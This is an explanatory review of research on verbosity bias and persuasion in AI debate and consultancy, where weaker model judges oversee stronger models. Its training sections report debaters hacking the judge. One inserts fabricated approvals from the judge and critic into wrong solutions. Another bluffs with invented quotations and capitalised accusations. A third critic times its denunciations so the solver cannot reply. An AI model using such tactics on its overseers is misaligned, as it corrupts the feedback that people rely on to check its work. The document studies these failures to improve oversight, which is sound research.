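GPT-3.5-Turbo was somewhat more favorable to the debaters with critics than the other judges were, so weaker judges may be easier to sway with length. But the differences are small, and Khan and colleagues suggest that some of them arose because GPT-4-Turbo selected the best-of-four drafts, which therefore suited its preferences better than those of the other judges.

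A filter like this makes comparisons between debating methods fairer, but it removes most of the variation needed to detect a length effect. Khan and colleagues measured 76% accuracy with model judges in debates with filtered turns, and Carro and colleagues capped turns at 100 words, so neither study shows how a judge would react if one debater wrote three times as much as the other.

### Do model judges favour the longer side in debates between people?

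Written debates between people rarely have turns of equal length, so they could show whether a model judge sides too often with the wordier debater. Researchers have tested model judges on such debates, but to study other questions.

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B judged 1,500 debates from debate.org, a website where users argued in writing and an audience voted for a winner. GPT-4 agreed with the audience in 86% of debates and GPT-3.5 in 82%. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates and agreed with the audience in 77% and 79%.

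The study tested for bias towards the option named second in the prompt, towards particular labels such as B over A, and towards the side that speaks last. It did not set out to measure bias related to length, but its result for speaking order shows that the form of a debate can strongly affect a judge. In a sample where the audience favoured each side equally often regardless of who spoke last, GPT-3.5 chose the side supporting the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last, but only 33% when the opponents did.

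Comparing speech lengths in these debates would be easy, but the audience's votes are the only standard of correctness, and the voters may themselves have favoured longer speeches. A judge can also agree with the voters often and still be erratic. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name the loser instead of the winner, its agreement with the audience fell from 82% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

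In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) report a result they call length bias. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments in 19 debates from strongest to weakest. The debates came from an online encyclopedia of pros and cons and contained about 13 arguments each.

The standard of comparison was a formal method called QuAD, which scores arguments using a human-annotated map of which ones attack or support which others. Every argument starts with the same score. Supporting arguments raise it and attacking arguments lower it, and a strong attacker lowers it more than a weak one. The number of words has no effect on the score. The models saw only the text, so they had to infer the attacks and supports from it.

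Sanayei and colleagues then sorted the arguments into four groups by length and calculated the correlation between the models' order and the formal order within each group.

| Prompt | Shortest arguments | Second group | Third group | Longest arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning plus one worked example | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
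| Reasoning plus three worked examples | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With the plain request, the models were best at ranking the shortest arguments and had the most trouble with the third group. Adding three worked examples to the prompt nearly removed the difference. The other prompts were less successful, and prompting for reasoning without examples gave the worst result in the table for the longest arguments.

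These numbers measure accuracy on long and short arguments separately, so they can't show whether the models prefer long ones. A judge could rank every long argument above every short one and still score a perfect 1 in all four groups, as long as it ordered the long arguments correctly among themselves and did the same for the short ones. Finding verbosity bias would require checking whether the models rank long arguments higher than the formal method does.

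The same models also did worse when there was more to read. On a debate from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with 33 and 0.33 for one with 39. Lower accuracy on longer material still matters for debate, because a confused judge is easier to mislead.

The largest of these comparisons, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), covered 23 judge models and 631 opening speeches averaging 614 words. Expert debaters delivered 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Each judge read one speech at a time and scored it from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its scores with those of 15 people. The main results break the scores down by judge, prompt and source of the speech, but not by length, so they don't show whether the judges preferred longer speeches.

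Strong judges scored long, poor-quality text harshly, which bears indirectly on the question. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave those same speeches. A judge that mainly rewarded length wouldn't separate the two so sharply.

Judges also preferred new speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of the expert debaters. Length is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers asked for 600 words and cut sentences from the end of any speech that ran over, so the new speeches were no longer than the average in the collection. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that style may have helped, because the GPT-4.1 speeches had clear paragraphs with an opening, separate arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

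### Would a current judge respond the same way?

The judges in all of these experiments are old models. GPT-4-Turbo, the only judge in the word-count tournament, dates from late 2023, and the newest models in the speech comparison date from the first half of 2025. In padding tests of chatbot answers, even judges of similar age differed greatly in how much they favored the longer text, and some showed no clear preference for it. A current judge might therefore give a 300-word debater a smaller advantage than GPT-4-Turbo did, or none.

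However, better reasoning doesn't guarantee better judging. Sanayei and colleagues also tested DeepSeek R1, a much larger model trained to reason step by step. On the encyclopedia debates, it ranked arguments less accurately than all four general-purpose models, partly because it often didn't follow the required answer format.

A useful repeat would use the same questions as Khan and colleagues, with a current model as the judge, and test three versions of each debater: one with 100 words and one quotation per turn, one with 300 words and three quotations, and one with 300 words and one quotation. If the 300-word version with one quotation beat the 100-word version, more evidence couldn't be the reason.

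## Do extra rounds, or a long case with no opponent, mislead the judge?

Extra rounds of debate rarely help a model judge, and they can make a weak judge less accurate. Extra speeches from a consultant with no opponent can do more harm, because model judges tend to accept the only case presented. The amount of text seems to matter less than whether an opponent can reply.

### The rounds test

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions about the science-fiction stories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, with best-of-16 selection. If the usual word limits applied, a transcript could grow from 300 words after one round to 1,800 after six.

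In debate, model judges were generally most accurate after one or two rounds. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. In consultancy, accuracy rose as the rounds went on. The researchers still chose three rounds for their other experiments, so that debaters could criticise each other in round two and defend themselves in round three.

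They offer several explanations but tested none of them directly. One is that weaker judges can't weigh a long exchange. Another is that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive over time, partly because the correct debater chooses poor quotations. In 67% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the correct debater had used its evidence badly. Sometimes it repeated quotations from earlier rounds, so the extra space added little to its case.

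The idea that the incorrect debater gains over time conflicts with another result in the paper. When GPT-4-Turbo rated drafts for best-of-16 selection, it gave the incorrect debater a lower chance of winning in each successive round. It rated each draft against a placeholder reply, so the ratings don't measure quite the same thing as a verdict. But GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy is no reason to think the incorrect debater gained, since accuracy would also stay level if extra rounds helped both sides equally or helped neither. The explanation fits GPT-3.5-Turbo better, because its accuracy did fall.

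Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions between rounds of consultancy makes the judge less sycophantic, meaning less ready to accept whatever the consultant claims. Incorrect consultants did become less persuasive over the rounds. The researchers say in one place that correct consultants did too. If so, the persuasiveness of incorrect consultants must have fallen more, because accuracy rose.

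This is plausible, but each extra round added both a question and up to 300 more words from the consultant, so the test can't separate their effects. A consultant with the wrong answer may also run out of good quotations. In debate, letting a model judge ask questions lowered its accuracy.

Other studies provide little evidence that letting the judge ask questions helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared one turn with three on nine datasets, ranging from reading comprehension to mathematics. They found no significant effect on accuracy in debate or in consultancy, even though the judge can ask two questions in a three-turn consultancy and none in a one-turn consultancy. They describe this as consistent with Khan and colleagues' results, but it matches only the results for debate with a strong judge. In preliminary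 tests, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions, and they left questions out of their main experiments.

### What does the 900-word budget make equal?

Khan and colleagues capped debate and consultancy transcripts at 900 words each, so debate could not win just by showing the judge more text. The prompts asked a consultant for 200 words a turn and each debater for 100, so a typical transcript was probably closer to 600 words.

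The consultant gets twice as many words to argue for its answer as each debater does. If a judge is swayed by the amount of argument for an answer, this higher word limit makes an incorrect consultant more persuasive than an incorrect debater, even apart from the lack of an opponent.

Kenton and colleagues instead asked both consultants and debaters to write at most 150 words a turn. The table shows the maximum number of words over three turns, excluding the judge's questions.

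| Study | Consultant, for its one answer | Each debater, for its answer | Whole consultancy | Whole debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 900 | 450 | 900 | 900 |
| Kenton and colleagues | 450 | 450 | 450 | 900 |

Under the second arrangement, the consultant can write no more than a debater, but the judge reads twice as much in debate. Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy in both studies, so its advantage is unlikely to come mainly from the judge reading more text or from the consultant having more room to write. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and mostly different questions, but together they are more informative than either alone.

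Kenton and colleagues limited the length of each turn, partly to reduce verbosity bias. They tested the effects of the number of turns, speaking order, best-of-N selection and several changes to the judge's prompt, but they didn't vary turn length, so their study doesn't directly measure the effect of length.

### How readily do judges agree with a consultant?

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can't be very accurate when half the consultants are arguing for wrong answers. If it accepts a share c of the correct consultants' answers and a share i of the incorrect ones, its accuracy is

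$$\alpha = \frac{1 + c - i}{2}$$

A judge with an average acceptance rate of 90% can't exceed 60% accuracy, which it would reach by accepting every correct answer and 80% of the incorrect ones. Khan and colleagues measured 54% accuracy for model judges, which would fit a judge that accepted about 94% of correct answers and 86% of incorrect ones.

Making the consultants more persuasive made this worse. As Khan and colleagues increased the number of drafts in best-of-N selection, incorrect consultants gained more than correct ones and the judge's accuracy fell. The consultants had the same word limit throughout, so the drop probably had little to do with length. That particular judge may have been part of the problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a judge trained to be better calibrated and found no clear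 relationship between a consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy.

An assigned consultant often has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen, which makes consultancy a rather artificial comparison. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it believes. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a source text and 71% of those with images. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong.

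In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it believes and an opponent argues for the other. Compared with open consultancy, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. The debater had the same word limit as the consultant, so adding an opponent roughly doubled the length of the transcript, and the judge became more sceptical.

That scepticism didn't always raise overall accuracy. On the reading questions, judges were more accurate in open consultancy, because agreeing with a consultant who is right 88% of the time usually gives the right answer. But agreeing is a dangerous way to supervise a model, because the judge also approves the model's mistakes.

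### What happens when the proposer keeps talking?

Elasky and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of extra one-sided text. In their experiments, a strong model (the proposer) writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In consultancy, the proposer then defends its solution in two speeches. In debate, a critic first says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and then both models give two speeches. The researchers also ran both formats on the same solutions without the later speeches. They gave every speech a fixed budget and compared formats rather than lengths.

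They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1. The measure penalises automatic agreement. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but scores only 0.38.

The same team's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds mathematics problems. In the table, the first model in each pair argues and the second judges.

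| Task and models | Solution only | Solution and proposer's speeches | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
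| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

On mathematics, the proposer's speeches worsened all three judges' scores by 0.07 to 0.11. On code and logic, they changed the scores by −0.01 to +0.05. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that full consultancy led less capable judges to agree with wrong solutions much more often than seeing the solution alone did. On the logic puzzles, the proposer's explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to approve more wrong ones.

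The later speeches mattered much less once a critic had spoken, changing the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics fell by 0.05. Qwen3-4B is one of the weakest judges in the set, so its drop resembles GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline in the rounds test.

Adding a second one-sided speaker didn't help either. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend their own solution without seeing the other's. Compared with the single-consultant setup, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score didn't change significantly, and the Qwen3-4B judge's score fell by 0.056. The second consultant added another solution as well as more text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

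The evidence doesn't suggest that long transcripts overwhelm a weak judge and stop it from checking anything. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. On code, gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% of the reviewed verdicts when given only the solution and in 82% when also given the proposer's speeches. The rate was 16% with a critic's opening and 31% in full debate. The judge apparently relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking, but with or without a critic, it checked more often when the transcript was longer.

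### When does an opponent's reply protect the judge?

In the experiments on code and logic, debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. Debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judges in those pairs approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct ones. In all three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge usually checked the critic's objection. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge did not usually check the objection, and debate made no detectable difference.

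The benefit also depends on how much help the judge needs. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033, because the stronger judge could resist an unopposed proposer. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the advantage, to 0.073. The simpler prompt removed four instructions, including one to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which improved the judge's consultancy verdicts.

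A critic can also become the speaker who misleads the judge. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge is largely accepting the critic's view without checking it.

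An earlier experiment shows that a judge can do very badly when the opponent has no reason to expose errors. In the experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, two GPT-5-mini proposers each wrote a solution to the same programming problem. The judge, GPT-5-nano, could approve both solutions, one or neither. It approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each proposer also defended its own without seeing the other's defence, and 90% when the two debated. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate after the separate defences and 11% after a debate.

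Both formats had two speakers and two rounds of speeches, so length is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one must be right. They later abandoned this format because proposers who are scored only on their own solutions have no incentive to engage with each other.

These results suggest that more text does not persuade a judge by itself. A long one-sided case is risky mainly because nobody with both the ability and the incentive to find its errors gets to reply, and the judge's own questions have so far been a poor substitute. Judges could still have a smaller preference for length, as the tournament by word count suggests. These comparisons can't rule that out, because none gave a consultant more words while keeping its evidence and the number of questions the same.

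## What happens when debaters are trained to win against a model judge?

Training puts a judge under more pressure than prompting does, because a prompted debater writes more or less as it normally would, while reinforcement learning makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever wins votes. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic this way in their 2026 study at Google DeepMind, its critiques grew longer and it came to win almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They attributed this to the judge's verbosity bias, which is plausible, but they report no test of it, and trained critics have also misled judges in short texts.

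### Earlier training experiments

The first attempts used the same kind of story questions as Khan and colleagues. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Radhakrishnan's work at Anthropic in 2023 did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues had more success in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates. The model then wrote alternative speeches for the same side of the same question, and the researchers trained it to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points when two copies of the model debated each other, but training consultants brought no such gain.

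The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the judge was unaffected by length, because when two copies of the same model debate, learning to write longer speeches gives neither an advantage. Kenton and colleagues instead trained their model for two different roles, and a biased judge could consistently favour one role.

### Alice, Bob and the eight votes

Kenton and colleagues train a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, on competition mathematics problems. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles under different prompts and trains in both at once. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. Each player reasons in private before writing, and the judge sees only what the players write for it.

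The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, and each player's reward is its share of the eight votes. The researchers have the correct answers but don't use them to compute rewards, so they can see when Alice starts to win without being right. The judge solves about 67% of the problems correctly on its own. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it.

Bob's only role is to make the rewards more accurate. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post about the study that they would keep Alice's solution and discard the rest of the debate. They don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice learns to write correct solutions.

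For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one solution, she gave the wrong answer to a counting problem, then added a long run of invented approvals from Bob and the judge and predicted an "easy win". The judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

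Alice had no word limit, and much of that solution repeats the same conclusion. But the solution also contains fake endorsements, so the judge's approval can't be attributed to length.

### What happened without a word limit?

In preliminary runs, Bob could also write as much as he liked. His critiques grew much longer, and he was soon winning on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues add in the blog post that accuracy collapsed. Alice gets close to two thirds of the problems right at the start of training, so a judge who nearly always sides with Bob must reject many correct answers.

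The collapse probably happened because Alice's rewards stopped varying. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards for different attempts. If Bob wins every vote whatever Alice writes, her correct and incorrect solutions all earn zero, so training doesn't favour the correct ones. Since one model plays both roles, further training as Bob could also make it worse at playing Alice.

Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's wins to verbosity bias, but they report no learning curve, win rate or average critique length for these runs, and no test of how the judge responds to a padded critique. They seem to infer the bias from the fact that Bob's critiques grew longer as he came to dominate, and that he stopped dominating once he had a word limit. We would see the same pattern if the judge were swayed by something else that longer critiques have room for, such as more objections, more invented quotations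 or more insistence that Alice is wrong. A word limit cuts back all of these at once.

The blog post also mentions that Bob replies second. He can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while her solution has to withstand any critique he might make. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bob still replied second after the researchers limited his word count. But having more words may have helped him exploit the advantage.

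Soumik's padding test is some evidence that this judge has a verbosity bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger, related model, tended to prefer padded answers when it had to reason step by step. Kenton and colleagues also told their judge to think step by step. But Soumik's judges were comparing two answers, which is a different task from deciding whether a critic has found a real mistake.

Researchers could, with little effort, run a similar padding test on Bob's short critiques and have the same judge vote again. They could also shorten his long critiques while keeping every objection and see whether he loses votes.

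If the judge has such a bias, debaters would probably learn to exploit it during training. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training with only a fifth of the problems. A model trained on the correct answers then did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When the reward came from the judge, this gap grew far less. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, Bob can write a long critique of any solution, but he has to look for a real mistake in each one separately.

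### What did the word limits do?

In the main experiments, Bob's prompt set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting his private reasoning, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. With Bob under this limit, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer than in training without him, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without Bob. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the chance that debate's peak was truly higher at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

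The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. They could find each run's peak because they had an answer key. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily end up with a worse model from after the peak.

The exact word limit seems to have mattered little. Kenton and colleagues report that training and peak accuracy were similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, and they pool these runs with a fourth that used a different prompt. With only one run at each limit, they could have missed a small difference.

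Alice's accuracy remained stable when Bob could write 150 words. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of how many votes he won, but it gives no hint that he did much better than with 50 words, which we would expect if every extra word won him more votes. With 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game. The researchers didn't try limits above 150 words, so we don't know how many more words Bob would need before Alice's accuracy collapsed.

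With a 100-word limit, Bob also seems to have run out of ways to improve fairly early in training. The researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Against the same version of Alice, later versions of Bob did better for roughly the first quarter of training but showed no consistent gain after that. Alice kept improving until training was about 40% complete.

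### What can't a short critique explain?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the limits, which is that a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error clearly. Some subtle errors can still be pointed out briefly. In one debate, Alice looks for the smallest possible value of an expression and assumes that a certain boundary case can occur. Bob objects, in fewer than 80 words, that an equation which needs three positive roots has only one real root in that case. He is right but doesn't prove it, so the judge has to work through the algebra before ruling against Alice. A judge who couldn't do the algebra would need a longer explanation.

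A longer explanation might not have worked. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as correct or incorrect, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

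### Bluffing within the limit

Bob's default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions and name only the one decisive error in an incorrect one. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he quibbled over ambiguities in the wording of the problems. A prompt that told him to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. His reward depended only on votes against Alice, and it overrode the instructions. Researchers who want to restrict what a trained debater writes probably need to add a penalty, as Kenton and colleagues did for length.

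The standard judge could resist some of Bob's quibbles. In one debate, he accuses Alice of contradicting herself about when three numbers form a geometric sequence. The judge checks her algebra at length and finds her answer correct.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing. He made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold and capitals. His valid objections were nearly always that Alice had copied something incorrectly. The judge was easily swayed. Bob stayed within his word limit, so a short critique can also mislead a judge that doesn't check the mathematics.

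Letting Alice reply made the weak judge more reliable. Its verdicts worsened more slowly when she had a rebuttal, which also had a word limit, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge also went back to discussing mathematical details. In one debate, Bob can't find a mistake and just urges the judge to look closely at a derivative Alice calculated. She replies that the calculation is standard and explains what it shows, and the judge accepts her answer, which is correct.

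The players' behaviour was less encouraging, as Alice used her rebuttals to attack Bob in bold and capitals, much as he had attacked her. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help because the judge already performed well without one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Khan and colleagues, whose weaker judges became less accurate after the second round of debate. But their debaters could already answer each other in that round, whereas here Alice can answer Bob only in the rebuttal. An extra turn may help a weak judge when it lets a debater expose a bluff, but only add more to read when the debaters have already replied to each other.

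### Can a critic hack the judge without writing more?

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its critic seems to have misled the judge mainly through tone and timing. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and each text could be at most 768 tokens, or a little under 600 words. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, often for being incomplete. In a version that gave it the last word, it learned to call the solution correct in its first reply and then denounce it in its second, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

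That limit is about four times the highest one that Kenton and colleagues used, and the critic's texts may still have grown within it. The judge and the problems also differed, so we can't tell whether a limit of 150 words would have helped. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems before training, which left it little to learn. Even so, the solver's accuracy rose while the judge's verdicts got worse.

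Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Bob invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, explain that a judge can make many mistakes and still train a solver well if its verdicts favour correct solutions on average. If Bob's critiques take the same share of votes from correct and incorrect solutions, the correct ones still keep more votes. If his critiques win every vote, that difference disappears, which is probably what went wrong in the runs without a word limit.

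Arcadia Alignment's own experiments use best-of-N selection as a low-compute substitute for training. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. The judge, a weaker model, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct after reading a critique.

Without a critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this. Making the critic more persuasive, by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one, made almost no difference to how often the selected solution was correct.

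The researchers prompted the critic to write one to three paragraphs and, on the programming problems, to give the strongest one to three flaws, which left it little room to overwhelm the judge with text or objections. They also checked whether debate was helping only because it used more text. When they let the solver think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, though not on the proofs. Because this control concerns the solver's thinking, it can't show whether the judge would side more often with a longer critique.

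Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of the same incorrect solution, and the shorter one was far more effective. The solver had proposed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. The longer critique included several small cases that all seemed to fit the formula, followed by an insistence that the formula must be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The shorter critique included a claim that in one small case the formula gives 6 when the true answer is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

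Arcadia Alignment count this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer in that case is 5. The network is a centre joined to two end points. The walk starts at the centre, reaches one end in one step, and then takes four more steps on average to reach the other. Both the formula and the critic's arithmetic are therefore wrong. The judge gave a one-word verdict with no reasoning, and a precise, confident claim was apparently enough to convince it.

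Making more objections sometimes backfired. The researchers had switched off the critic's private reasoning to save money, so it often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before it reached a real one. By then, they found, the judge had become suspicious of anything it said.

None of this rules out the problem Kenton and colleagues describe. Best-of-N selection picks the best critique for each question from those written by an unchanged model. In training, a habit that wins a few extra votes on every question, such as writing slightly more, can grow stronger with each update until critiques are far longer than any the original model would have written. Arcadia Alignment's researchers recognise that training may favour tricks that work on every question, and they plan to compare their method with full training runs.

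## Are human judges swayed by length as well?

When people compare two chatbot answers, they tend to choose the longer one, and in one large study they did so slightly more often than a model judge. Nobody appears to have tested whether people also favour the wordier of two debaters. The debate studies with human judges gave both debaters the same word limit. One of them compared short debates with long ones, but that can only show whether extra reading makes people less accurate.

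### Equal limits for both debaters

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Limit per debater per turn | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 19 students and researchers, who also debated | 750 characters | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 paid annotators | 150 words | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Online participants, one debate each | 100 words | 58% | 49% |

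Most of the people in the first study were on New York University's debate team. Khan and colleagues started with 30 annotators and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. Those 21 gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. In debates, they were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

Carro and colleagues report low figures because their test was harder. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and chose topics few people know much about, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic, and debaters had no source text from which to offer verified quotations. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. In consultancy it did not change significantly, going from 51% to 49%.

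Equal length limits make a preference for length hard to detect, as in the studies with model judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the two debaters together used an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available per round. Even if one debater always used the full 750, the other would have averaged 569, so the longer turn would have been only about a third longer.

The researchers had practical reasons for their length limits. Michael and colleagues found in pilot debates that people didn't always fill a longer turn and sometimes couldn't fit a complete argument into a shorter one. Carro and colleagues chose a 100-word limit to hold their participants' attention. Partly for the same reason, the researchers cut it to 50 words in a condition where participants discussed the debate with two language models.

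That is a sensible precaution with judges recruited online, but it assumes that they would read longer turns less carefully, which the study didn't test. If they do, length could sway them a lot, since people who skim are more likely to judge an argument by how thorough it looks.

### What misled the judges?

The total length of a debate varied in the study by Michael and colleagues because the judge decided when to stop. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies with a human consultant lasted 4.0. Michael and colleagues report that debates were about a third shorter, but this seems to refer to rounds. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, which makes debates only about a tenth shorter.

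They don't report whether judges made more mistakes after reading more. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because judges ask for another round when they are unsure, so the longest debates will tend to be the hardest.

They read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded why, often giving more than one cause. Their percentages for debates are consistent with a total of 24 mistakes.

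| Cause of the mistake | Share of wrong verdicts in debate | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

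In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge had read too little. The penalty for continuing was so small that a judge who was 90% sure would have gained from another round if it raised their confidence to 92%. Michael and colleagues suspect they hadn't accounted for how the time and effort of judging another round would discourage judges from continuing.

Missed arguments could be a sign that judges had too much to read. They make up a larger share of judges' mistakes in debate than in consultancy, both in the first study and in Khan and colleagues' study (25% and 11%). But judges made fewer mistakes overall in debate. They missed something important in about 6% of all debates and 5% of all consultancies in the first study, and in about 3% and 2% in the second. Following two debaters doesn't seem to have made judges much less attentive than following one consultant.

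Neither list of causes includes siding with the longer argument. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the researchers weren't looking for it. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate the evidence, the clarity of the arguments and how well the debaters had answered each other, but not to comment on length. Judges may also be influenced by length without noticing.

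### What do judges say they rely on?

Human judges mostly say they rely on quotations. Khan and colleagues surveyed their annotators partway through the project, and 13 of the 16 who replied said they based their decisions mainly on quotations. In feedback sessions, the judges in Michael and colleagues' study advised one another to press consultants for plenty of evidence and to distrust AI debaters who offered few quotations. Judges who rely on quotations may prefer a longer turn because it contains more of them.

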